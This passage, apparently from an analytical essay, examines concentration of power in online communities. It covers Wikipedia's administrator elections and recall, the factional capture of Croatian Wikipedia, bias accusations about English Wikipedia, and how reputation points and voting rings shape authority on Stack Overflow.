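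That is plausible, but the regression may not separate the two explanations as clearly as the figures suggest. The amount of text in an election can only grow as votes arrive, so it rises with arrival order. Chen and colleagues also used the logarithm of the amount of text, which rises most with the first few comments. If comments change most among the first few dozen voters, this measure would fit better than arrival order whatever the cause. The study also could not vary what voters saw, as the vote-herding experiments on other sites did.

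Chen and colleagues also compared insiders, meaning regular voters who need not be administrators, with occasional voters. They linked editors who had voted in the same elections and gave the highest scores to those with many links to other well-linked editors. As an election went on, insiders' comments lost less substance than those of voters at the edge of the network.

The regulars may therefore do much of the checking that everyone else relies on. This work is useful, but it could also give them more influence than their number of votes suggests. The study cannot measure that influence because it does not trace whose evidence later voters accepted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it also cannot distinguish voters who read the evidence and agreed from those who read nothing. They have not yet checked the software's scores against human readers' judgements.

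### What the winners did afterwards

Chen and colleagues used public logs to test whether thin reasons led to worse administrators, and found no significant relation between divergence and the performance of 1,902 winners. Their performance index combined the number and variety of an administrator's actions, length of service, continued activity, and whether the administrator avoided removal for misconduct. Administrators whose voters had given thinner reasons served somewhat longer, by 173 days for each standard deviation of divergence.

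Chen and colleagues also compared candidates on either side of the 75% line. Someone with 76% support is probably much like someone with 74%, so passing is largely luck near the line, and the comparison resembles an experiment. Statisticians call this method a fuzzy regression discontinuity, "fuzzy" because crossing the line changes the chance of promotion without deciding it. The promotion rate jumped from 17.8% just below the line to 81.1% just above it, but the index of later activity did not jump. The estimated effect of promotion ranged from −0.38 to −0.23, depending on how close to the line candidates had to be, and none of the estimates was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues infer that candidates who barely pass make no worse administrators than others.

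The comparison does not seem to support this. Losing candidates can't block users or delete pages, so promotion should raise an index of administrative activity almost automatically. Chen and colleagues describe collecting logs only for winners and do not explain how they scored the losers. The estimates are also not especially close to zero for an index that averages components measured in standard deviations. The comparison among winners is better evidence, though it doesn't show whether the rejected candidates would have made better administrators.

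The larger problem is that the index counts an administrator's blocks but not whether they were fair. An administrator who blocked a rival faction's editors every day for ten years, and whom nobody dared to challenge, would score very well. The index also treats long service as success, although entrenched administrators serve for a long time too. Chen and colleagues accept that they did not measure quality, so their result shows only that deferential voting did not produce administrators who were idle or whom the community later dismissed.

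### A closed shop or an unwanted job

Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation examined the shortage of administrators in *Fueling Volunteer Growth*, using logs from 284 language editions between January 2018 and June 2025. The number of active administrators rose in 51% of the editions and stayed level in another 33%. But it fell in 14 of the 21 editions with at least 20 administrators active each month, and English Wikipedia had the largest decline. In ten of those 14 editions, new recruits were consistently too few to replace the administrators who left, although administrators were not leaving at an unusual rate.

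English Wikipedia has lost more administrators than it has gained in every year since 2011. In 2025, according to Wikipedia's desysoppings by month page, 48 administrators lost or gave up their rights, seven regained them and 21 were new. Some of the decline reflects the removal of administrators who were already inactive, since the two largest drops, in July 2011 and January 2023, happened when the community began applying new inactivity rules.

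The Foundation's late-2024 survey somewhat supports the view that few people want the job. It covered six language editions and drew replies from 2,244 editors who met the formal requirements but had never applied. Of those on English Wikipedia, 62.7% had little or no interest in becoming administrators. Across the six editions, uninterested editors mostly said that they would rather edit articles (66.2%) or that the work took too much time (54.7%), and about a third feared conflict. Few blamed the selection process. Among the 805 current administrators who replied, 52.2% called recruitment an essential priority, which one would not expect if they were trying to keep their privileges to themselves.

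The same survey also contains signs that administrators are a closed group. Just over half of current administrators thought it was too difficult to become one, and about as many had found the unofficial requirements at least somewhat difficult to meet. Interviewees from English and Indonesian Wikipedia said that candidates were expected to have an existing administrator as a sponsor, and that voters might hold self-nomination against them. These expectations resemble the unwritten entry conditions Freeman described in the women's movement.

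The survey of eligible editors also left out anyone who had applied and failed, the people most likely to complain of exclusion. A former administrator on English Wikipedia called her own candidacy "the worst week of my life", and editors who have watched a few candidates go through a hostile week may sincerely come to prefer writing articles.

The history of applications suggests that closure and lack of interest are connected. These averages come from the yearly totals on Wikipedia's RFA by month page and stop before the first secret-ballot election:

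| Period | Requests per year | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 452 | 69% |
| 2006–07 | 908 | 42% |
| 2008–12 | 282 | 34% |
| 2013–17 | 53 | 43% |
| 2018–23 | 21 | 66% |

Voters rejected a growing share of candidates while hundreds were still running each year, and then the number of candidates fell sharply. The few recent candidates have usually passed, although the later pass rates are somewhat inflated because administrators had begun deleting hopeless requests. The earlier rejections may be part of the reason so few people run today. But the candidates of 2008 may have been weaker than those of 2004, and ordinary editors as well as administrators voted against them. The evidence fits an unappealing job and a discouraging selection process better than a deliberate effort to keep people out.

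### Secret ballots since 2024

English Wikipedia has since changed how it chooses administrators but not the job itself, which offers a rough test of that explanation. Editors failed to agree on elections in 2021. The 2024 review of requests for adminship began from the premise that the community widely regarded the existing process as "toxic and hostile", and it led to a trial election that October. Candidates can still choose the older process.

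Under the 2026 rules on Wikipedia's administrator elections page, an election takes place about every five months. Editors question all the candidates together for five days, then have seven days to vote by secret ballot. There is no fixed number of posts. Anyone with at least 70% support and 20 supporting votes becomes an administrator, and bureaucrats have no discretion over the result.

The first election drew 35 candidates, compared with 19 requests in all of 2023, so the public process had evidently put some people off. Voters elected 11 of them. Nine of 17 candidates won in July 2025, and six of eight won that December. The falling number of candidates suggests that the first election cleared a backlog of people who had been waiting for a gentler procedure, and that there were few other potential candidates. Even so, elections produced 15 of the 21 new administrators in 2025. Bluerasberry,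 Bri and colleagues (2026) reported in *Offline* that in May 2026 voters turned down two candidates and gave every winner between 80% and 90% support.

With secret ballots, candidates avoid a week of public verdicts and voters can't follow a running tally. But voters no longer have to give reasons, so nobody can repeat Chen and colleagues' analysis on these ballots. Secrecy also makes some kinds of cheating harder for ordinary editors to spot. During the first phase of the 2024 review, the editor Johnuniq warned that paid editors could build up a hundred dependable voting accounts to oppose anyone who had acted against paid editing. The fear is reasonable, since a faction rigged administrator elections on Croatian Wikipedia. As a safeguard, three editors with access to voters' technical data, including their internet addresses, look for duplicate accounts and strike out their votes before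 the count. This should catch a careless cheat, but not a group of real people who have agreed how to vote.

Other administrators act as monitors and keep order during the discussion. After a dispute about monitors who had removed questions, editors agreed that monitors may deal with "blatantly inappropriate" ones, as Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 (2026) reported in *Again and Again*. Monitors may vote, but they may not nominate candidates or publicly state an opinion about them. The role gives existing administrators a small power to decide which questions candidates face.

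### Removing an administrator

For most of Wikipedia's history, ordinary editors had no vote on whether an administrator should stay. They could take a case of abuse to the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors that rules on serious disputes. In February 2020 the committee removed two long-serving administrators, one of them in office since 2005. Bri (2020) reported in The Signpost that an arbitrator in one of the cases spoke of dispelling a "blue wall of silence", a phrase for police officers protecting their colleagues. Some administrators had also promised to step down or face a new vote if enough editors asked, but this was voluntary.

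The 2024 review made recall compulsory. According to Wikipedia's administrator recall page as of August 2025, any editor with at least 500 edits and an account at least 30 days old can start a petition. If 25 editors sign within 30 days, the administrator must face a new vote or lose the post. Administrators are safe from new petitions for twelve months after winning a vote and for six months after a petition fails. Nobody may sign more than five active petitions, which limits how many administrators a single group can pursue.

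An administrator facing recall needs less support than a newcomer. In a new public request, 60% is enough, and bureaucrats can decide to keep someone who gets between 50% and 60%. A secret-ballot election requires 55%, so an administrator with 56% support would keep the post in an election where a newcomer with 69% was rejected. The lower thresholds favour those already in office, but there is a case for them, because anyone who blocks users and closes disputes for years will make enemies. They also prevent 25 hostile editors, who are enough to force a vote, from removing an administrator without wider support.

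In December 2024, a contributor to The Signpost (2024) found it hard to imagine an administrator keeping the role once a petition had succeeded, although someone who had been through the process disagreed in the comments. If the contributor is right, a petition with 25 signatures almost amounts to dismissal, and a small organised group could use one against an administrator whom most editors would have kept.

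Editors have used the procedure. One petition reached 25 signatures within three weeks in July 2025. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2025) reported that another administrator lost the post in September after a successful petition. An administrator also failed to win re-election in December. By Leach's definition of oligarchy, this matters more than the shortage of recruits, because members now have a working way to remove administrators. It is less certain that they could remove one with many friends among the regular voters.

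## How Croatian Wikipedia was captured, and the cases compared with it

From 2011 at the latest until 2020, a small group of administrators ran Croatian Wikipedia and slanted its articles towards the Croatian far right, and other editors had no working way to remove them. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill reconstructed the takeover from interviews in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), and asked why Serbian Wikipedia, which has the same software and a closely related language, seemed to have escaped. Their explanation is plausible, but two cases cannot show which of the differences between the sites mattered.

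### The takeover

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can mostly understand one another. Wikipedia had a joint Serbo-Croatian edition from January 2002, and separate Bosnian, Serbian and Croatian editions had opened by February 2003. The joint edition still exists, and all four editions largely govern themselves.

Between 2005 and 2007, the founders of the Croatian edition became much less active and a second generation of administrators replaced them. One editor remembered the new group's leader as someone who wanted to "rule Wikipedia". For a time this person was almost the only active bureaucrat and so controlled who could become an administrator. Other editors could rise only through personal ties to the group.

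A second administrator then built what one interviewee called a "personality cult". This administrator set up private chat channels, mainly on Discord and Telegram, and installed friends in official roles. Two of them became checkusers, the editors who search technical data for duplicate accounts, so the group now held the role most likely to expose it. The same interviewee said that one of the two eventually fabricated data to try to clear a member of the group.

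Members of the group settled their positions in the private chats and then presented them on the site as nearly unanimous. Freeman had described a similar habit among friends in the women's movement. Telegram launched in 2013 and Discord in 2015, so these channels cannot explain how the group first gained control, although it may have used other channels earlier.

The group also rigged administrator elections with sockpuppets. Serbian Wikipedia made this harder by requiring voters to have a certain number of recent edits and an account that had been active for at least three months.

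Administrators blocked editors who criticised them, and Croatian Wikipedia had no written policy on when a block was justified. An administrator blocked one editor under a rule against hate speech after the editor pointed out the site's far-right bias. Administrators kept deleting another editor's additions on LGBT subjects over points of language and style. Several interviewees said that a sizeable share of the editors stopped contributing, which left fewer people to oppose the group.

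The article on Jasenovac is the best-known example of what the group did with its control. The Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state, ran Jasenovac, the third-largest concentration camp in Europe during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". The Croatian article also gave known Holocaust deniers' low death tolls the same weight as historians' estimates. This is much firmer evidence of goal transformation than Shaw and Hill's count of reverts, because anyone can compare the article with the historical record and with Wikipedia's own rules on sources.

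### How it ended

Smallbones (2021) wrote in *Croatian Wikipedia*, a report for The Signpost, that editors had complained about the administrators since about 2007 and that the press had covered the matter since 2010. In 2013 editors opened a formal discussion on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all the language editions handle shared business, but the administrators stayed in power for another seven years.

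Volunteers eventually ended the takeover. In November 2020, after another discussion on Meta-Wiki, they banned the group's leading administrator, who edited as Kubura, from every Wikimedia project. Many of the others in the group also lost their posts, largely because of volunteers. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* credits the ban to the Wikimedia Foundation, but the Foundation's investigator did not start work until February 2021.

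The Foundation published the resulting assessment that June. Its anonymous author, an outside expert on disinformation who spoke the language, concluded that the group seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". The author partly blamed the split into national editions, which let editors sort themselves by political outlook and deprived each edition of the disagreement that usually improves articles. The author recommended that the Croatian community rebuild its institutions with outside help, choose administrators jointly with the related editions and consider merging with the Serbo-Croatian one. The author also warned that banned administrators might return under new accounts and retake the site.

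The assessment also criticized the wider system. Discussion on Meta-Wiki had failed for years, and editors had nowhere else to raise the problem. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks" of separate editions for one language area. Each edition's independence had protected the group by making outsiders reluctant to interfere. Still, Croatian editors could eventually appeal to an outside community, which members of a stand-alone forum could not do.

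### Three conditions for capture

The split cannot fully explain the capture, because it also produced the Serbian and Bosnian editions, and no group took those over so completely. To find out what else differed, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people between April and October 2022. Five had mainly edited Croatian Wikipedia, four Serbian and one English. The other five worked across editions on tasks such as fighting vandalism. The researchers sorted the interviewees' remarks into themes and derived three conditions that make capture more likely.

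The first is that a wiki is worth capturing. The Croatian and Serbian editions each reached about four million devices a month, while the Serbo-Croatian edition reached two million and the Bosnian one million. National stories also mattered more to editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions. A Serbian editor described the Serbo-Croatian edition as a place for "outcasts" who fitted in nowhere else, which would make it a poor platform for nationalists.

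The second condition is closed appointments. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled making anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and after two months a bureaucrat. As a result, many people with differing views held power early on. On Croatian Wikipedia, by contrast, newcomers depended on the favour of the existing group.

The third condition is personal rule in place of written rules. Serbian Wikipedia had a procedure for removing administrators and a detailed policy on blocking. In June 2021, the Croatian page on administrators had a general description of the role, a quotation from Jimmy Wales and a list of names, but no procedure for removing them. One Croatian editor compared the administrators to "medieval lords", which is close to Schneider's implicit feudalism. Interviewees also credited Wikimedia Serbia, a registered charity that supports the Serbian projects.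 It does not usually interfere with articles, but its public work draws outside attention, which would make a takeover harder to hide.

Kharazian and colleagues combine the second and third conditions in a two-by-two grid. They draw it once for wikis that are attractive targets and once for those that are not, since nobody is likely to bother capturing the latter. For attractive targets, it gives these levels of risk:

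| | Insiders control appointments | Appointments are open |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules limit administrators | Medium | Low (Serbian) |
| Administrators rule by personal authority | High (Croatian) | Medium |

According to the model, a community needs both open appointments and written rules. Open appointments alone could let in a hostile faction, since a rule that promotes anyone after a month's editing would also promote the faction's members. If a community had only written rules, a closed group could be left to interpret them.

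### What two cases can support

Kharazian and colleagues chose their main cases because one wiki had been captured and the other apparently had not. Choosing cases this way is useful for finding possible causes but poor for testing them. The Croatian and Serbian editions differed in both appointments and rules, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Neither wiki belongs in the cells marked "medium" risk, and that rating is inferred from the model.

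Missing rules may be a result of capture as well as a cause, because a group that has captured a wiki will not want to write a procedure for its own removal. The Croatian page from June 2021 dates from after the group's fall, so it cannot show which rules existed in 2007. Closed appointments are also hard to treat as a separate cause, because a group that decides who gets office has already achieved much of what capture means, which leaves the model less to explain.

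The account of the early years relies on people's memories of events up to 18 years earlier. Much of its information about appointments on both the Croatian and Serbian sites comes from one founder of Serbian Wikipedia, who might think his own project had made the better choices. The researchers contacted two former Croatian administrators who had reportedly played key roles, but neither replied. None of the researchers spoke the language fluently, so they interviewed in English and read discussion pages in machine translation. The same themes appeared in those pages and in the interviews, which is some reassurance, and interviewees from both wikis agreed about the main differences.

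Size is another possible explanation. From 2016, Serbian Wikipedia averaged 318 active editors a month and Croatian Wikipedia 181, and a small group can dominate a smaller community more easily. Kharazian and colleagues accept that the Serbian community is naturally larger but argue that the hostile atmosphere on the Croatian site widened the gap. By their figures, Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian 4.9 million. If Croatian speakers had edited at the Serbian rate, their wiki would have had about 213 active editors. On that estimate, the number of speakers explains roughly three-quarters of the difference, and the hostile atmosphere explains at most a quarter.

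However, small size did not make capture inevitable, since the Bosnian edition had only 44 active editors and nobody took it over. Kharazian and colleagues would answer that it was less worth capturing, but their interviewees judged its value after they knew the outcome, and an edition that escaped capture will tend to look in hindsight as if nobody had wanted it.

A balance between factions might explain the Serbian result better than open appointments do. One Serbian editor recalled a split between liberals and right-wingers that was "really like 50-50". Neither side could impose its version without a fight, much as the two factions in the printers' union kept each other in check. Kharazian and colleagues attribute this diversity to early openness. They may be right, but the split could also reflect who happened to join. An equally open Croatian wiki with a large nationalist majority might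 still have elected nationalists.

Recent events have made the comparison harder to interpret. On 30 March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned six Serbian editors from all its projects. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, reported that the Foundation gave no public reasons, as is usual with its bans. Their list shows that three of the six were administrators, two of whom were also bureaucrats. Three other administrators then gave up their powers. The loss was severe because the wiki had only about ten active administrators for more than 700,000 articles.

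Serbian magazines had previously accused the site of nationalist revisionism about the Yugoslav Wars and of pro-government language about the country's anti-corruption protests. But an experienced Serbian editor told The Signpost that the six did not seem to be connected. They included supporters and opponents of the government, and people who had mostly kept out of politics. Without seeing the Foundation's reasons, nobody outside it can tell whether the six worked together. If they did, the model's example of a low-risk wiki was less safe than it looked, but the Foundation may instead have been dealing with separate cases of misconduct.

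The shortage of administrators suggests that a wiki's risk can change even if its rules stay the same, a possibility the grid leaves out. A wiki that appointed administrators freely in 2004 may have few left twenty years later.

### Other language editions

The Azerbaijani edition is the closest parallel to the Croatian case. Editors complained on Meta-Wiki about sockpuppets, unjustified blocks and decisions that a few people made in WhatsApp and Facebook groups. They linked these practices to revisionist articles, particularly about the Armenian genocide. The discussion closed in July 2019 and led to the removal of one administrator. A steward, one of the volunteers with powers across all editions, acknowledged that the problems went deeper. Kharazian and colleagues also mention public reports of similar arrangements on the Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions, in varying detail.

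These cases suggest that the Croatian pattern can recur, but they do not test the model, because nobody has compared them with editions that had the same conditions and were not captured. Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and most old versions of their rules are still public. Researchers could record how each edition appointed and removed administrators in, say, 2008, and then check which editions a faction later took over.

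The Chinese edition may need a different explanation. In September 2021 the Foundation announced it had banned several administrators over "infiltration concerns". They were accused in later reporting of promoting a pro-Beijing viewpoint, interfering in elections and harassing other volunteers, including one case of physical assault. Kharazian and colleagues point out that government pressure, which they did not find in the Croatian case, would probably change how capture works. A state can threaten volunteers offline, where a wiki's rules don't protect them.

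### Accusations about English Wikipedia since 2025

Capturing English Wikipedia would give a group much more influence than capturing Croatian Wikipedia. Developers have trained every major language model on Wikipedia, according to the website Legis1, so a slanted article can influence people who never visit Wikipedia. Since 2025, critics have argued that organised groups are steering some English Wikipedia articles, especially those about Israel and the Palestinians.

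The accusers rely largely on two reports from 2025. In March the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a report alleging anti-Israel and anti-Jewish bias among Wikipedia's editors. In April the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, described a pro-Kremlin effort to manipulate Wikipedia articles and news sources that AI developers use for training. Interference by a foreign state calls for different defences from bias among volunteers.

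In rulings in late 2024 and January 2025, English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee banned or restricted a number of editors who worked on articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, some of them for coordinating outside the site. These rulings are better evidence of coordination than patterns of editing, because people who care about the same subject often edit the same articles and agree with each other without ever having been in contact. But the committee judges editors' behaviour, not the content of articles, so its rulings do not establish how far the coordination changed what readers saw. It also considers evidence about private messages confidentially, which protects people's identities but prevents outsiders from checking its conclusions.

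Politicians have asked for more of this information. Wasserman Schultz, Bacon and other members of Congress from both parties sent a letter requesting data on disputes, reverts and administrators' actions that involved antisemitic or anti-Israel bias, and the Foundation's lawyer replied in May 2025. That August two Republicans, James Comer and Nancy Mace, opened a formal inquiry. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* (2025) describes the inquiry's subject as organised efforts to influence American public opinion in breach of Wikipedia's own rules.

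The House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote to the Foundation asking for six sets of records going back to January 2023. These included the Arbitration Committee's files on editors' conduct and any analysis of coordination by foreign governments or within academic institutions. The House committee also asked for the names, internet addresses and activity logs of editors whom the Arbitration Committee had acted against. It cited the ADL and the Atlantic Council but presented no new evidence of manipulation, and it accepted that almost every online platform faces such attempts.

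Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus 'Bias' Complaints* (2025) replied that the Constitution gives Congress no authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. That argument would hold even if the accusations were true. The request for names also threatens volunteers. Whoever wrote the Croatian assessment stayed anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment, and people who helped The Signpost cover the Serbian bans asked for anonymity out of fear for their safety. The House request covers only editors who have faced sanctions, but others who work on the same subjects could reasonably worry about being next.

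Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Wales and now criticizes it, blames the Foundation. In JNS's *House panel probing organized efforts to distort Wikipedia including entries on Israel*, he complained that the Foundation refuses to identify the most powerful editors or overrule editors' decisions. The Croatian case partly supports the second complaint, since the Foundation let a faction run an edition for years without intervening. But the Serbian bans illustrate a drawback of intervention. When the Foundation removes administrators without explaining why, the community cannot tell whether the Foundation has rescued it from a faction or overruled its own decisions.

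The accusations made so far about English Wikipedia fall short of the capture seen on Croatian Wikipedia. The Croatian group controlled appointments, checkusers and blocks, whereas critics of English Wikipedia mainly allege slanted articles and secret cooperation. One of Kharazian and colleagues' interviewees thought private cliques posed little danger on English Wikipedia because its existing power structures were hard to subvert. Another pointed out that even English Wikipedia has obscure articles with too few editors to watch them. A group might dominate such articles without holding any office, though articles about Israel attract far more scrutiny than most.

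The inquiry had added little public evidence by late October 2025. An aide to Mace said the Foundation was in contact with the committee but had not yet met its request for documents, according to JNS's *Six weeks after deadline House panel still awaits bias Jew hatred materials*.

In June 2026, WHP 580's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026) reported that Sanger had lost the right to edit. Critics may compare this to the actions of the Croatian administrators, who blocked people for alleging bias. The comparison would be fair if the block punished Sanger's opinions, but not if he had broken a rule that administrators enforce against everyone and he could appeal to editors outside the dispute.

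## Reputation points as a source of power on question-and-answer sites

Members of Stack Overflow elect a few moderators, but the software grants most other powers based on members' reputation points. Nobody has to approve a promotion, so insiders cannot refuse to appoint people the way the group on Croatian Wikipedia did. But points do not expire, so someone who joined early can keep their powers for years after they stop contributing.

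### How points turn into powers

Leaving out a few bonuses, and the "bounties" that members can offer for a good answer, a member's total of points is roughly:

*R* = 1 + 10*u* + 15*a* + 2*e* − 2*d* − *v*

- *u* is the number of upvotes on the member's posts, and *d* the number of downvotes.
- *a* is the number of the member's answers that the person asking has marked as accepted.
- *e* counts minor services, such as suggesting an edit that reviewers approve.
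- *v* is the number of downvotes the member has cast on other people's answers. The charge discourages careless downvoting.

A user's reputation never falls below 1, and upvotes and edits together can add at most 200 points a day. These values come from Stack Exchange's *how does reputation work*, a guide for the network that includes Stack Overflow, and from two Stack Overflow help pages, *TEAMS reputation* and *whats reputation*.

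The software then compares the total with a series of thresholds. Meta Stack Exchange, the forum where members discuss how the network runs, has a full table of them. The most important on Stack Overflow have been:

| Points | Power |
|---|---|
| 15 | Upvote posts |
| 125 | Downvote posts |
| 2,000 | Edit other people's posts without review |
| 3,000 | Vote to close or reopen questions |
| 10,000 | See deleted posts and vote to delete closed questions |
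| 20,000 | Vote to delete answers with negative scores |

Members with fewer than 2,000 points can still suggest edits. Two reviewers' votes are generally enough to apply or reject a suggestion, according to *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026). Some powers grow as a member earns more points. On the network's mathematics site, according to the help page *moderator tools*, a member with 10,000 points can cast five votes a day to delete posts, plus one more for every further 1,000 points, up to 30. A member therefore needs 35,000 points to reach that limit.

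Points show that people liked what a member wrote. They are weaker evidence that the member can judge which questions deserve to stay. In Stack Overflow's early years, the software also did not explain new powers to the members who gained them. The company's *Membership Has Its Privileges* compared this to gaining "superpowers overnight" with no instructions. Codidact, a rival site, avoids the problem by granting each power separately. According to its *User Abilities (privileges)*, members who show that they can edit well gain more freedom to edit, and voting to put questions on hold is a separate ability.

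### Points earned by old answers

Users can gain authority on these sites after they stop contributing. Suppose a programmer joined in 2009, wrote 200 answers, reached 2,500 points and never came back. Other programmers keep finding the answers through search engines and give each one two upvotes a year. At 10 points per upvote, that adds 4,000 points a year, or about 11 a day, far below the daily limit. The programmer would gain the right to close questions about six weeks after leaving, to delete them after just under two years, and to delete other people's answers after four years and five months.

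A newcomer who writes four answers a week, each with one upvote and half of them accepted by the askers, would earn 2,080 points from upvotes and 1,560 from acceptances in the first year. That total of 3,640 is less than the absent programmer earns without doing anything.

These powers are also very hard to lose. Each downvote removes two points, so a member with 20,000 points would have to receive about 8,500 downvotes to fall below the threshold for closing questions. The software cancels votes when one person downvotes many of another's posts in a short time, so a downvoting campaign would probably fail. Elected moderators can suspend an account, but ordinary members have no procedure for taking away another member's power to close questions. By Leach's definition, this is a sign of entrenchment.

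The system is still more open than Michels's party because any number of members can pass 3,000 points. The absent programmer also has no influence unless they return to the site and vote. If an oligarchy exists, it is more likely to consist of the few members who vote on closing questions every day than of everyone entitled to vote.

### Concentration and the effect of a name

In *From Asking to Answering*, Bachschi, Hannák and colleagues (2020) used data from July 2019 to measure how unevenly points were distributed among members in each topic. In the large programming topics they compared, the top tenth of users held between 77% of the points (for ajax, a technique for building web pages) and 89% (for the languages C++ and Python).

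Figures like these would only show participation inequality on Wikipedia, but Stack Overflow's software gives members power in return for their contributions. Members can use that power outside the topic in which they earned it. For example, someone with 3,000 points from answers about C++ can vote to close a question about Python.

It is less clear whether concentration keeps others from taking part. In the raw data of Bachschi and colleagues, people active in topics with a strong elite were less likely ever to post an answer. After the researchers controlled for other differences, these people were more likely to post one, though they asked more questions first. The model also gave each user's favourite topic its own baseline, which leaves few differences between topics for estimating an elite's effect. A strong elite may even be a good sign in a new community. *Sustainability of Stack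 Exchange Q&A communities* (2022) compared young sites that survived with ones that closed, and points were more unequal on the survivors in every comparison except astronomy.

People who already have many points could gain more if voters favour them for it. Good answerers collect both points and votes, so a correlation between the two would not show whether voters do this. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) used instrumental variables, a method that requires something that affects a person's points but not the quality of their next answer. They chose the popularity of the questions the person had answered in the past. Two equally good answerers may have very different totals because one happened to answer a question that many more people later looked up.

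Dev and colleagues studied three Stack Exchange sites other than Stack Overflow, which was too large to compare with them. They call the effect of points on votes small. With both points and scores in logarithms, their coefficients are roughly 0.08 on the English site and 0.05 on the mathematics site, so doubling someone's points raises an answer's score by only about 4% to 6%. But members' totals differ by far more than a factor of two. An answer from someone with 10,000 points would score nearly 50% higher on the English site than an identical answer from someone with 100, and about 25% higher on the mathematics site. Gold badges, rare awards that appear beside a member's name, had a larger effect.

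These estimates may still be too high. The popularity measure adds up all the questions a person has answered, so it rises with experience, and practice probably improves people's answers. Voters may also be right to trust a familiar name when they cannot check an answer.

### Voting rings

Some members cheat to gain points. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, read 1,697 posts from forums where members discuss the sites, and found 74 that described ways of manipulating points. The most common was the voting ring, in which one member asks a question, friends answer it and they all upvote one another. Other members awarded bounties to friends or made pointless edits for two points each. The ranking of voting rings as most common is not very informative, because the researchers found the posts by searching for the words "voting ring".

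Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also searched public data for isolated groups whose members repeatedly answered one another's questions. Their most successful search required at least eight such answers, all within 24 hours of the question. It flagged 37 groups with 111 members. Stack Overflow had removed points from 73% of those members, compared with 7% of a sample of members whose points had merely risen faster than average.

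The researchers treated the removal of points as proof of fraud, but members also lose points when someone who voted for them closes an account for ordinary reasons. Even if all 111 were cheats, they would be very few among more than a million active users. The true number could be much higher, since the search covers only one pattern and Stack Overflow deletes the accounts of the worst offenders. Fraud can earn a user many points. One user lost 1,820 in a single correction, well over half the number needed to vote on closing questions.

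"Closing rings", whose members vote together to close other people's questions, are closer to capture than rings that only collect points, because their members use power. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote a contributor who was sure that closing rings existed but not sure that they were malicious. The researchers did not try to measure these rings.

### Closing a question

The help page *view close votes* explains that nobody can add an answer to a closed question. Stack Overflow's *cast close and reopen votes* lists the accepted reasons for closing a question, including that it duplicates an older one, lacks detail or mainly asks for opinions. Closing can also lead to deletion. When Stack Overflow introduced tools for members with 10,000 points, those members could vote to delete a question two days after it was closed (*New 10k Rep Tools Now Available*, 2009). Under the 2020 rules in Stack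 Overflow's *trusted user*, members with 20,000 points could vote to delete a badly rated question immediately.

Closing or reopening a question used to take five votes. In August 2019 the company cut the number to three for thirty days. Risdal reported in *Experiment results* that members nominated about as many questions for closure as before, but more of the nominations succeeded. Reopenings increased by an even larger proportion. The number of questions closed at least twice rose from 100 to 188, and the number closed without agreement on the reason rose from 49 to 560. The second increase worried the company, because people whose questions are closed need to know what to fix. It wanted to require agreement on a reason before making the change permanent.

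The experiment compared one month with the months around it, so other changes on the site could have affected the figures. The change still fairly clearly gave more power to members who took part regularly, because three like-minded members could now close a question, which had taken five, and three others could reopen it. Risdal noted that "a very small group" did the closing and reopening.

### Whether experienced users shut out newcomers

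Some criticism of question closing has come from Stack Overflow's own staff. According to *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), Jay Hanlon, a vice president, acknowledged that many people found the site hostile or elitist, particularly newer programmers, women and people of colour. In December 2025, staff wrote on the site's discussion forum that members were closing 40% to 50% of new questions every month.

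In *The meristocracy theory of community*, a former community manager at the company writes that members earn authority through ability, but once they have every power, other people's votes stop mattering and the site works "more like an aristocracy". The manager once restored a deleted question about why the makers of a program gave it away free, and a small group of experienced users reacted angrily. They may have resented the challenge to their authority. The essay's more charitable explanation is that the company had asked them to enforce standards and given them tools that mostly remove things. The manager had also spent years answering emails from people the software had barred from asking questions, and after reading their posts was nearly always glad they had been barred.

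The defence of curation is reasonable. Someone searching for a solution does not want to read forty versions of the same question, and most people who benefit from a tidy archive never post. The staff also admitted that most newcomers' questions do not meet the site's standards, despite sixteen years of attempts to change that. A high closure rate is therefore compatible with both sound curation and insider capture. A fair test would be to have independent programmers judge a sample of questions without knowing which ones members had closed or how many points the askers had.

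Tickoo, Chauhan and Gupta (2022) conclude in *Friendliness Of Stack Overflow Towards Newbies* that the site has little bias against new users, and their data offer some support for this. They counted as newcomers everyone in their first twelve months on the site. Askers had accepted 72% of newcomers' answers, and newcomers had written 47% of all accepted answers.

The totals imply that askers accepted only about 41% of everyone else's answers, so newcomers apparently did much better than experienced members. This comparison is suspect because everybody was a newcomer when the site opened in 2008, including the experts who later collected the most points, and many of the questions they answered then were probably easy ones that nobody had asked before. More importantly, askers decide which answers to accept, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how experienced members treat newcomers' questions,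 which is the main complaint.

### The 2023 strike

In the summer of 2023, Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike because the company had stopped them from removing AI-generated posts. After negotiations with their representatives, the company agreed to let such posts be removed, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024). The moderators had no formal power over the company, but they could withhold the unpaid work that kept spam and bad answers off the site.

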